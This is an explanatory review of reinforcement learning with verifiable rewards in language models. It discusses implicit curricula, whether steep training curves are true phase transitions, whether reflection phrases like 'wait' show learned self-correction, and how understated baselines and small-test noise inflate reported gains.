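A real training run contains thousands of problems of varying difficulty, and progress on one can help with another. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyze such a mixture mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They show that the model moves from easy problems to hard ones without anyone scheduling them in that order, and they call this an implicit curriculum.

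In the task, the model gets a starting state and a list of L operations, applies the operations in order, and earns a reward only if the final state is right. The model is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind most language models. One part of it can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly and stays frozen during training. RL trains only the attention, which has to find the next operation in the prompt, so the model has to learn to chain together operations it can already do one at a time.

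The key quantity is the margin Δ, the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Huang and colleagues prove that the learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

At a margin of 0.5, the signal from problems with 35 operations is about a billion times weaker than the signal from problems with five. At a margin of 0.95, it is only about five times weaker. In the full theory, longer problems also start with a smaller margin because attention is spread over more operations. Short problems therefore have to raise the margin before long ones can contribute.

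Whether this goes smoothly depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. Suppose each level is R times as long as the one before. In the theorem, a level is "visible" when its average reward reaches 1% and "mastered" at 99%. If R is large, the model has almost finished learning one level before the next gives any usable signal. By then the factor 1 − Δ has made the easier level's signal tiny too, so the margin grows very slowly. The plateau between mastering one level and seeing the next grows as d^(C − 1), where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant set by the frozen part. Once the new level is visible, the time to master it grows only in proportion to its length, apart from logarithmic factors, so a rapid rise follows the long plateau.

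If R is moderate, such as 2, the levels overlap. The next level becomes learnable while the current one still gives a strong signal, and the exponent in the plateau drops to at most CR/(C + R) − 1. With C = 10 and R = 2, it falls from 9 to at most about 0.67.

The metric argument also applies to this theory. For a problem with 35 operations, a reward of 1% corresponds to a margin of about 0.88, ignoring lucky guesses. Most of the margin's growth therefore happens while the reward curve looks flat, and a per-step measure would show that growth.

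Huang and colleagues' experiments support the plateau better than the sudden rise. In a small synthetic version with problem lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the model improved at one length and then the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, performance on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run, without the predicted jump.

They then used GRPO to train two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, to multiply numbers of equal length. The smaller model scored zero throughout 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers, but passed 90% within 100 steps when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. When the training data mixed lengths with small gaps between them, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the next shorter one. With large gaps, such as four, ten and eighteen digits for the bigger model, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at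 zero to the end. The DELTA experiments on programming problems do show a plateau followed by a jump.

The theory also varies difficulty only by making problems longer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may instead need rarer atomic skills, or planning and search, which their analysis doesn't cover.

### What would justify the term "phase transition"

Researchers often call a steep curve a "phase transition," a term from physics. When water freezes, its molecules change their arrangement, and the change is sharper the more molecules there are. A steep curve alone doesn't show that a model has reorganized internally or that the change gets sharper with scale, so evidence of both would help.

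The first sign is a quantity other than the score that changes with the jump or before it. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. The usual task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers identified the algorithm that trained networks used for this task, then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. It had been developing gradually while the networks were still doing badly on new examples. Test accuracy jumped only when the algorithm was complete and the network shed what it had memorised, so the late improvement did reflect a new internal mechanism.

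*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in all five training runs of a small model, several measures of its output shifted during the same stretch of training, while the loss curve stayed smooth. For instance, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

Barez and colleagues point out a weakness in such evidence. Researchers nearly always find the early signs by working backwards from a known jump. With enough internal measurements, some will probably move at about the right time. A measure chosen in advance would be much more convincing, especially if it predicted when the jump would come.

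There is also some evidence that RLVR changes models fairly steadily. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the parameter updates mostly follow one fixed direction, the average gradient of the answers that succeeded at the start of training. If a model moves along a nearly straight line while its score jumps, the jump may just be the point on that line where a rare success becomes common.

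The second kind of evidence is a change that gets sharper as the system gets larger. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the modulus, the number of hours on the clock, as the system's size and kept the network the same. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five strongest directions, rather than its accuracy. They then varied the share of all possible sums used in training, with 13 clock sizes, 10 shares and 50 random seeds for each combination.

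As the clock grew, activity switched from diffuse to concentrated over a narrower range of training shares. A statistic that physicists use to locate transitions gave roughly the same location for different clock sizes, a training share of about 0.39. In a closer study with clocks of up to 397 hours, the estimate was 0.42 and the spread between sizes shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

Bi and colleagues also looked at how much the results varied between seeds. If the change were steep but smooth, the peak of this variation should level off as the system grows, but it kept growing. Continued growth fit the data better than levelling off by 11.4 points in the first study and 16.8 in the second on the AIC, a standard measure of fit, where a difference of 10 already counts as strong support. They could not tell whether the transition was continuous or abrupt in the physicists' sense.

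This is a good standard, but it doesn't directly support any claim about a jump in a training curve. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of training data and measured each network at the end of training, so the transition they found is between networks trained on different shares of the sums. Their networks also learned from worked examples rather than through RL.

A similar test for RL could vary the length of the problems, with many runs for each length. It would have to avoid exact-match scores, which get steeper with length simply because every step must be correct. On a five-step problem, the reward goes from 1% to 99% as per-step success rises from 40% to 99.8%. On a 35-step problem, the reward rises by the same amount as per-step success goes from only 88% to 99.97%. If a per-step or internal measure also became steeper with length, there would be some basis for the term "phase transition".

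### Jumps that averages hide

A smooth curve can hide sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 200 problems during a run of 1,000 steps, and each goes from never solved to always solved within a few steps. If these jumps are spread evenly over the run, average accuracy rises in a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden by the average loss curve in a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves revealed when the model learned each digit position. It didn't reveal when the model learned to carry a digit, because one example can depend on several skills learned at different times. The researchers found that only after also splitting each loss curve by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving.

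Averages can also hide losses. *RLoop* (2025) tracked individual problems during RLVR and found that the model kept learning to solve new ones while forgetting how to solve others. Average performance stagnated as the forgetting came to offset the learning, so a flat average may hide substantial gains and losses.

Averaging over runs has a similar effect. If ten runs each jump at a different step, their mean rises gradually, even though none of the individual runs did. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes when they trained small models on addition with many different seeds. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the mean rose much more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. Depending on the seed, performance across the same sequence of sizes could jump suddenly or improve steadily. Chance could likewise determine when a single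 RL run jumps, or even whether it jumps at all.

Plotting each problem and each run separately solves most of this, and can also give a clue to the cause of a jump. If scores on a hundred unrelated problems jump at the same step, a shared cause such as the answer format is more likely than the model having learned to solve each problem individually.

### The same skill with or without a jump

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the model starts with the same atomic skills and learns to chain the same operations whichever mixture of problems it trains on. It learns this fairly steadily when the gaps between difficulty levels are small, and in sudden jumps when they are large. The shape of the curve depends on the choice of training problems, so it can't be used to tell whether the base model already had the skill.

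Developers therefore need separate tests for whether a change was abrupt and whether it gave the model a new ability. To show that a change was abrupt, they need a continuous measure, enough samples to detect rare successes, and separate curves for individual problems and runs. These don't show whether the ability is new, which depends on what the base model could do before RL.

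## Does "wait, let me re-check" show that a model has learned to correct itself?

Claims that RL gives models new abilities rest on transcripts as well as training curves. In the best-known transcript, DeepSeek-R1-Zero broke off with "Wait, wait". Phrases like this show that RL taught the model to find and fix its own mistakes only if the base model does not already write them, training makes them more common, they mark actual changes in the solution, and those changes improve the answer.

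### Reflection words in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for reflection words in the answers of base models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families. Each model answered 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset eight times at each of ten temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model draws its tokens), which made 40,000 answers per model.

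Some models wrote phrases like this before any RL. Qwen models wrote "recheck" and "rethink", Rho-Math wrote "re-evaluate", and DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". The Qwen2.5 models did this most often, and most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from them. Such phrases in a transcript from one of those attempts are therefore poor evidence that RL created the behavior.

In their later paper, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on 500 MATH problems and found reflections there too. In one answer, about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. This anecdote is at least as good as the famous one, and it comes from a model that had no RL training.

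Such counts depend heavily on the detector. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it often appears where the model isn't reconsidering anything, whereas DeepSeek counted it. Even "check again" can mislead, as in one answer where "increase k and check again" only described trying one number after another. GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used as a second detector, wrongly labelled an answer as reflective because the model tried 496, saw that it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. They therefore counted a reflection only when both detectors agreed. The choice of words also matters. The pilot study found no reflection words in Llama-3.1-8B, but the later paper, with a different list, found that Llama models often wrote "think again".

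In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also examined what the reflections achieved. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers, some confirmed a right answer and some fixed a wrong one. Others turned a right answer into a wrong one, or went round in circles without reaching any. They call the unhelpful kinds "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflection words appeared in wrong answers, but so did most of its words of any kind, since it got only 33% of a similar set of problems right with the same prompt template.

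### Counting the words during training

DeepSeek reported a five- to sevenfold rise in reflection words, but R1-Zero's answers also got longer. On MATH problems, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its wrong answers were also about eight times as long. If DeepSeek's figure counts words per answer, longer answers alone could explain the whole increase. A count per thousand tokens would show whether reflection words became more frequent relative to the length of the answers.

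In a small RL run in the pilot study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers first got shorter and then longer, but the number of reflection words didn't follow the same pattern.

Another run in the pilot study gives a better idea of what RL might be doing. Qwen2.5-3B had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target number. An answer in the wrong format earned 0, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and a right answer 1. For the first 88 steps the model mostly learned to finish in the right format, and its answers got shorter. After that it made more attempts within each answer, and both length and reward rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL made the model's existing, mostly useless retries effective. If so, RL sharpened an existing ability, which is still valuable. The reward curve fits their account, but they didn't measure how often a retry succeeded at different points in training.

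A model can also learn to retry more often without getting better at correcting itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity to push its answers off topic. They fine-tuned the model on artificial answers that each contained an error, an acknowledgement of it and a recovery. With more of these examples, the model retried more often, but its success rate did not increase. The training used worked examples rather than RL, and the continuing interference may have limited how good any correction could be.

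RL may also fail to produce self-correction when the base model is weak. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then tested them on problems paired with incorrect solutions. Training had not brought out self-correction in Korean.

### How to measure an "aha moment"

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million answers for changes of approach. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They tested 20 checkpoints of each run at four temperatures, with eight answers per problem. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics.

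The study looks for "reasoning shifts". An answer has one if it contains both a cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. A program searched for cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether there was a revision. Doubtful cases were counted as having no shift.

An "aha moment" is much more demanding. It belongs to a problem at a particular checkpoint, and it has to meet three conditions:

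1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a threshold.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its answers with a shift was below a second threshold.
3. At this checkpoint, answers with a shift are right more often than all answers taken together, by more than a third threshold.

Each threshold defaults to one in eight. Because there are eight answers, the first condition then means that the model has not solved the problem in any earlier test.

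Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all answers and did not become more common with training. Aha moments were rarer. Even with the loosest thresholds, only 92 of 16,000 pairs of a mathematics problem and a checkpoint qualified at temperature 0.7.

Some of this rarity comes from the definition, because the third condition requires at least one of the eight answers to contain a shift. In mathematics, 2.65% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers contained one, so at most about a fifth of the combinations could have qualified, whether or not the shifts helped. With only eight answers, a combination can also qualify by chance. In all five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print, only one of the eight answers contained a shift, and it was also the only one marked correct. In at least two of them, the printed answer is wrong: −1/8 for an expression that equals 1/8, and −1/27 for a problem whose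 answer is 27.

The prompts also encouraged shifts. The crossword prompt includes an instruction to begin any reconsideration with "Wait, we need to reconsider", and a worked example in which the solver rejects one reading of "Shoe liner at home on fish" before arriving at INSOLE. The same clue appears in the test, and one of the paper's aha moments is an answer to it that repeats the example's wording almost exactly, so the model may have copied its change of mind from the prompt.

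The evidence that GPT-4o can recognise shifts is thin. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 answers, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so people evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of approach. Annotators also looked for shifts in 100 mathematics answers that had no cue words and found none. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so shifts without a cue word could be as common as the ones the detector found.

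d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, the model trained after R1-Zero. About 5% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, contained a shift. (One passage in the paper gives 0.00–0.25%, but two of its tables agree on about 5%, and one of them lists 188 to 207 shifts in 4,000 answers at each temperature.) Even this figure may be too low for the model in normal use. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, and the judge saw only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 got only about half of the problems right, fewer than GPT-4o, which suggests that the set-up didn't suit a model trained to reason at length.

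### Why answers with shifts are less accurate

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for other answers. Most of that gap comes from mixing the three tasks. Rush Hour puzzles account for 83% of the answers with shifts, and the model almost never solved one. Even if shifts made no difference to accuracy within any task, answers with shifts would score only about 5% overall.

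Separating the tasks fixes this, but problems within a task still vary in difficulty. A model may change its approach more often on hard problems, which it usually gets wrong, so these changes could accompany wrong answers without causing them. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore ran a regression that compares answers to the same problem.

| Model and task | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Raw gap (points) | Gap within the same problem (points) |
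|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In mathematics, comparing within problems removes more than half of the gap, and nearly four-fifths for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining gap is negative, but its size is uncertain. Separate regressions for Qwen2.5-1.5B at three lower temperatures estimate the loss at about one point or less.

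Even if answers with a shift were reliably less accurate than other answers to the same problem, that wouldn't show that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times. Sixty attempts start well and end correctly. The other forty start badly and will end wrong unless the model changes its approach. It does so in ten of them, and four of those end correctly. Answers with a shift are then right 40% of the time and the others 67% of the time (60 out of 90), even though the shifts raised the total number of right answers from 60 to 64.

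The results for R1-Zero are more even. Liu and colleagues took the MATH problems on which it had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. The reflective answers were more accurate on just over half of the problems. Reflection may well be more common in attempts that are going wrong, so a roughly even split is compatible with some benefit.

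### Asking for a second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the effect of reconsidering by prompting a model to do it. They first collected an ordinary answer, then queried the model again with this text added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain about its tokens in its first answer.

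Chance alone can't explain this, because a fresh attempt under identical conditions would on average score the same as the first. But the second pass both told the model that something might be wrong and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which can improve answers even when nobody mentions an error. It may also have helped the model finish within the token limit or format its answer correctly. A neutral control would ask for a second solution of the same length without hinting at a mistake. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings, but all of them told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong, and they report no neutral version.

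The result also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.19. Because the figures combine checkpoints from before and during RL, they can't show whether training made the second look more useful. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can change a small model's performance, but weak evidence that the model learned to correct itself.

### When reflection spoils a right answer

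Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw the opposite of an aha moment while training Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO. In an "Oops moment", the model reaches the right answer, starts an unnecessary check, and changes the answer to a wrong one. In one example, it wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that weren't in the problem, and gave the wrong answer, 15. If self-correction were measured by counting reflection words, this example would count as a success.

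Whether reconsidering pays off depends on how many wrong answers a model repairs, how many right ones it spoils, and how many were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × spoil rate)

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 4B on 100 training problems. One round of revision spoiled 12 of the 59 right answers (20%) and repaired 27 of the 41 wrong ones (66%), for a net gain of 15. If a model with the same two rates started from 90% accuracy, revision would lower its accuracy by about 12 points. Self-correction therefore has to become more selective as a model improves, or it will start to reduce accuracy.

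Revision can raise a model's score substantially while still spoiling many correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their answers without any new information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points even though revision turned 19.1% of its right answers into wrong ones. The wording of the request also affected the balance between wrong answers fixed and right answers lost.

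Those are separate requests to revise. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked within single answers from eight reasoning models, comparing the first result the model stated with later ones. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that reflection removed very few of the errors in reasoning models' solutions.

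The 2% figure is less bad than it sounds. When most of the work is correct, most checks will find nothing wrong, and a long answer can contain several checks. If an answer had five reflections and each had a 2% chance of repairing it, about one answer in ten would be repaired. Repairs at that rate would matter in a contest like AIME, as long as Oops moments didn't cancel them out.

Ordinary RL does little to discourage Oops moments specifically, because it penalises a wrong answer as a whole. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, instead split each answer at the points where the model states a result, then rewarded the stretches that led to a right result and penalised those that led to a wrong one. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 59.5% with this method added to Dr. GRPO, compared with 58.1% for Dr. GRPO alone and 55.7%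 before this training. Dr. GRPO alone did better on AIME 2025, but the new method often made the model better at recovering from a wrong intermediate result, an ability that had stayed weak under plain GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

A reward for final answers might teach correction slowly because an answer that is right from the start earns as much as one that recovers from a mistake, and recoveries are rare. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), which studied models that take images as well as text, found that self-correction emerged only rarely under such rewards.

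### Corrections that these methods miss

The case against self-correction also has gaps. Comparing stated results misses any mistake that the model fixes before stating a result, so this method wouldn't have counted DeepSeek's famous "Wait", which came in the middle of a derivation. Detectors based on cue words miss corrections where a model drops a bad line of reasoning and starts a better one without comment. A model might also learn to avoid mistakes during training, in which case its reasoning would improve while its visible corrections became rarer.

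Most of the negative results also come from small models. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 31% to 35% in mathematics over 950 steps, with answers of at most 750 tokens. Self-correction could still have developed during R1-Zero's run, which was much longer and allowed far longer answers. Model size seems to matter too. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, training through revision worked much less well for a 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones. Reflection may well help stronger models more, though a benefit that comes with size wouldn't by itself show that RL is responsible.

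A more direct test would be to give the base model and the trained model the same half-finished solutions, some with a planted error. If the trained model has learned to correct itself, it should repair more of the faulty solutions and leave the sound ones alone, whether or not it writes "wait". The base model would need a suitable prompt and many attempts, since it may already be able to make the same repairs, only less often.

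## Was the model measured fairly before training, and is the gain larger than the noise?

When developers report that RL raised a score from 36% to 74%, the claim depends on the 36% as much as on the 74%. A gain is a difference, so an error in the starting score goes straight into it:

measured gain = real gain + error in final score − error in starting score

Suppose a model really improves from 60% to 70%, but a poor test set-up gives it only 45% before training. The developer will report a gain of 25 points, and 15 of them will be false. Such a set-up often lowers the score before training more than the score after, because RL trains the model under the developer's prompt, length limit and checker, and so adapts it to the conditions that hurt the base model.

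### How a base model loses points

A base model has learned to continue text plausibly rather than to answer correctly. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for base models, describes one that continued a question with a wrong answer and then explained, as a teacher might, why it was wrong. A program that checks only the first letter would count this as a failure of reasoning.

The prompt template matters too: in Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's template cost the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B most of its score.

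Base models also sometimes fail to finish their answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that as many as 40% of the same model's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition. In one case, the model was asked for the roots of an equation but repeated "Highlight" and never gave an answer. A short output limit similarly lowers the scores of models that reason at length.

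Temperature can favour either model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends finding the best temperature for each model separately. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) includes such a check on an RL-trained Qwen3-4B. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 58.3% of 120 AIME problems at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. Comparing a rival method only with the result at 0.4 would make the rival look about three points better than comparing it with the result at 0.6.

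Finally, the checker may not find the model's answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this contributes to the apparent gains of released models. Its main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained by RL on mathematics. Lyu gave them multiple-choice questions on other subjects and scored their saved answers twice. The first pass used answer extractors copied from public code, most of which look first for a letter inside a box. The second used an extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in the text.

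The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the second extractor. RL models putting their answers in the box accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors. When language models read the answers instead, the share was 77%. On one set of science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxes, 9.8 with Lyu's, and 1.0 with one from Qwen's developers that also picks up letters in the text.

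These percentages don't apply to published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some extractors on benchmarks they were not meant for. They also don't apply to every model. For a 32-billion-parameter base model and its DAPO-trained version, the format share was about 2%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. A developer can detect the risk before training by checking how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's output.

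### Seven papers with doubtful starting scores

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared RL papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Several of the papers reported that RL works with surprisingly little, such as a single training problem or the model's own confidence as a reward. The reviewers compared the score each paper gave for the model before training with official figures from Qwen's developers or results from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised tests. Most of the papers had substantially understated this starting score, and in "quite a few cases" the trained model scored lower than the base model does when tested properly.

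The table shows MATH-500 scores from *Spurious Rewards* and from Wang and colleagues' study of training on one problem. The starting scores for *Spurious Rewards* come from Graphcore Research's short note on the paper, which has the same title.

| Paper and model | Starting score in the paper | Standardised starting score | Score after RL | Reported gain | Gain over standardised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
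| *Spurious Rewards*, correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column is only an estimate, because it mixes two test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, and then the real gain would be larger than the estimate. Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models, but they asked researchers to publish their models and individual answers so that others could.

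Hochlehnert and colleagues provide an indirect check, since they tested other RL-trained versions of the same two base models under a single set-up. Oat-Zero, from the team behind Dr. GRPO, gained 15.1 points over the 7B base model and 21.8 over the 1.5B one. These figures are very close to those in the last column, which suggests that a little over half of the reported gains was real.

The most specific account of models that ended up below their proper starting score is second-hand. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the review, names two papers that rewarded a model's own confidence. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the base model reportedly beat the trained one once it used the usual answer format. In the other paper, Intuitor, the trained model reportedly failed to beat the base model's official score. The summary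 should be read with some caution, since it criticises Wang and colleagues for using a very low temperature such as 0.1, but they used 0 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on the small contests.

Wang and colleagues provide a clearer example in a side experiment, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for four steps only to make its output more random, with no reward for correct answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 57.2%, but this was still seven points below the untrained model's score under standardised evaluation.

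Some of the official scores came from prompts with a few worked examples, while the papers used none. The reviewers accept that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat changing the prompt, which requires no training. When Wang and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, the untrained 7B model scored 75.4%, only 3.8 points less than after RL. The 1.5B model gained less from the example, reaching 59.0%, compared with 72.8% after RL on the same problem.

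The October 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper addresses much of the criticism. They trained the 1.5B model with a reward for any answer the checker could extract, right or wrong, and its score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. The abstract therefore claims a gain of only 8.6 points "beyond format correction". The format reward probably taught the model to stop repeating itself and reach an answer, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. Misplaced correct answers don't explain the base model's low score, because when a language model looked for a correct answer anywhere in the text, the score was 35.8%, almost the same as with the strict checker.

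The Spurious Rewards team stood by its results. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, its follow-up post, reported that the findings held under several prompts. It also reported that prompting the untrained 7B model with meaningless placeholder text raised its score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and that this text also beat the prompt from the standardised tests. The version of the paper at ICML 2026 still reports gains of 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Testing several prompts is a good answer to the charge that one bad prompt produced the effect. Still, if nonsense text can add 19 points, the base model has no single true starting score, and a developer should compare the trained model with the best score the base model reaches under any reasonable prompt.

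### How much scores move without any training

Hochlehnert and colleagues examined how much test conditions alone can change a model's score. They varied one condition at a time on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, most of them already trained to reason.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed used to sample answers | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs |
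| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Cut-off for unlikely tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Type of computer | Up to 8 points |
| Testing software | No change for one model, 4.5 points for another |

The effects were largest on small tests such as AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under fixed conditions, with ten runs on each AIME contest and three on MATH-500. Some of the results are below. Each starting model is listed above the versions that other teams trained from it with RL.

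| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and training it further with RL mostly added little. The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks disappeared in the retest. DeepScaleR was the only RL-trained version of R1-Distill-1.5B that improved robustly across benchmarks.

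The gains from RL on base models held up much better in the retest. MATH-500 scores rose by 12 to 19 points in the examples above, far more than they varied between runs. The retest shows that many published gains were too large, but it doesn't support the view that RL gains are just measurement error.

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older contest. They may be right, but each contest has very few questions, so the difference may also be due to chance.

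### What a 30-question test can show

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers every question once and gets 30% right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured score, which here gives a range of roughly 14% to 46%.

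Part of this error comes from luck in sampling the answers, and the rest from the choice of questions. For n questions with k answers each,

variance of the score = variance of success rates between questions / n + average variance of answers to one question / (n × k)

Taking more answers per question increases k, which shrinks only the second term. For R1-Distill-1.5B, which averages 28.7%, the total standard error for a single run is about 8.26 points. The standard deviation between its runs on the same questions, which is the sampling part, was 4.8 points. Variances add, so the part due to the choice of questions is √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling part to 1.5 points, and 64 runs would cut it to 0.6, but only using more questions would reduce the 6.7 points.

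The choice of questions affects a gain less than a single score, because both models answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. How much it affects the gain depends on how evenly the improvement is spread across questions. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024. If it had improved by about the same amount on all 30 questions, a different set would probably show a similar gain. If the whole gain came from five questions that it solved 50 percentage points more often, the standard error from the choice of questions would be about 3.4 points, and another contest might well show a gain as small as 2 points or as large as 15.

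Sampling luck alone probably doesn't explain DeepScaleR's gain. With ten runs of each model, sampling adds a standard error of about 2.6 points to the difference between them. The standard error would have been 8.2 points, as large as the gain, if each model had been run only once. Hochlehnert and colleagues stress that the improvements of recent methods fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs. This is a strong objection to a gain measured in one run, but averages of ten runs vary less, so that range is too strict a test for them.

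### Lucky training runs and lucky checkpoints

The seeds in these tests control which answers a finished model samples, whereas a training seed controls randomness during training, such as the order of the problems and the rollouts the model writes. Testing one trained model 64 times gives a precise score for that model, but the developer has to train again to find out whether a second run of the same recipe would gain as much.

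This problem is older than RL for language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier warnings from RL research on games and simulated robots, including Henderson and colleagues (2018) on results that others could not reproduce and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on sensitivity to random seeds. Training a language model costs much more than sampling from it, so researchers still rarely repeat training runs.

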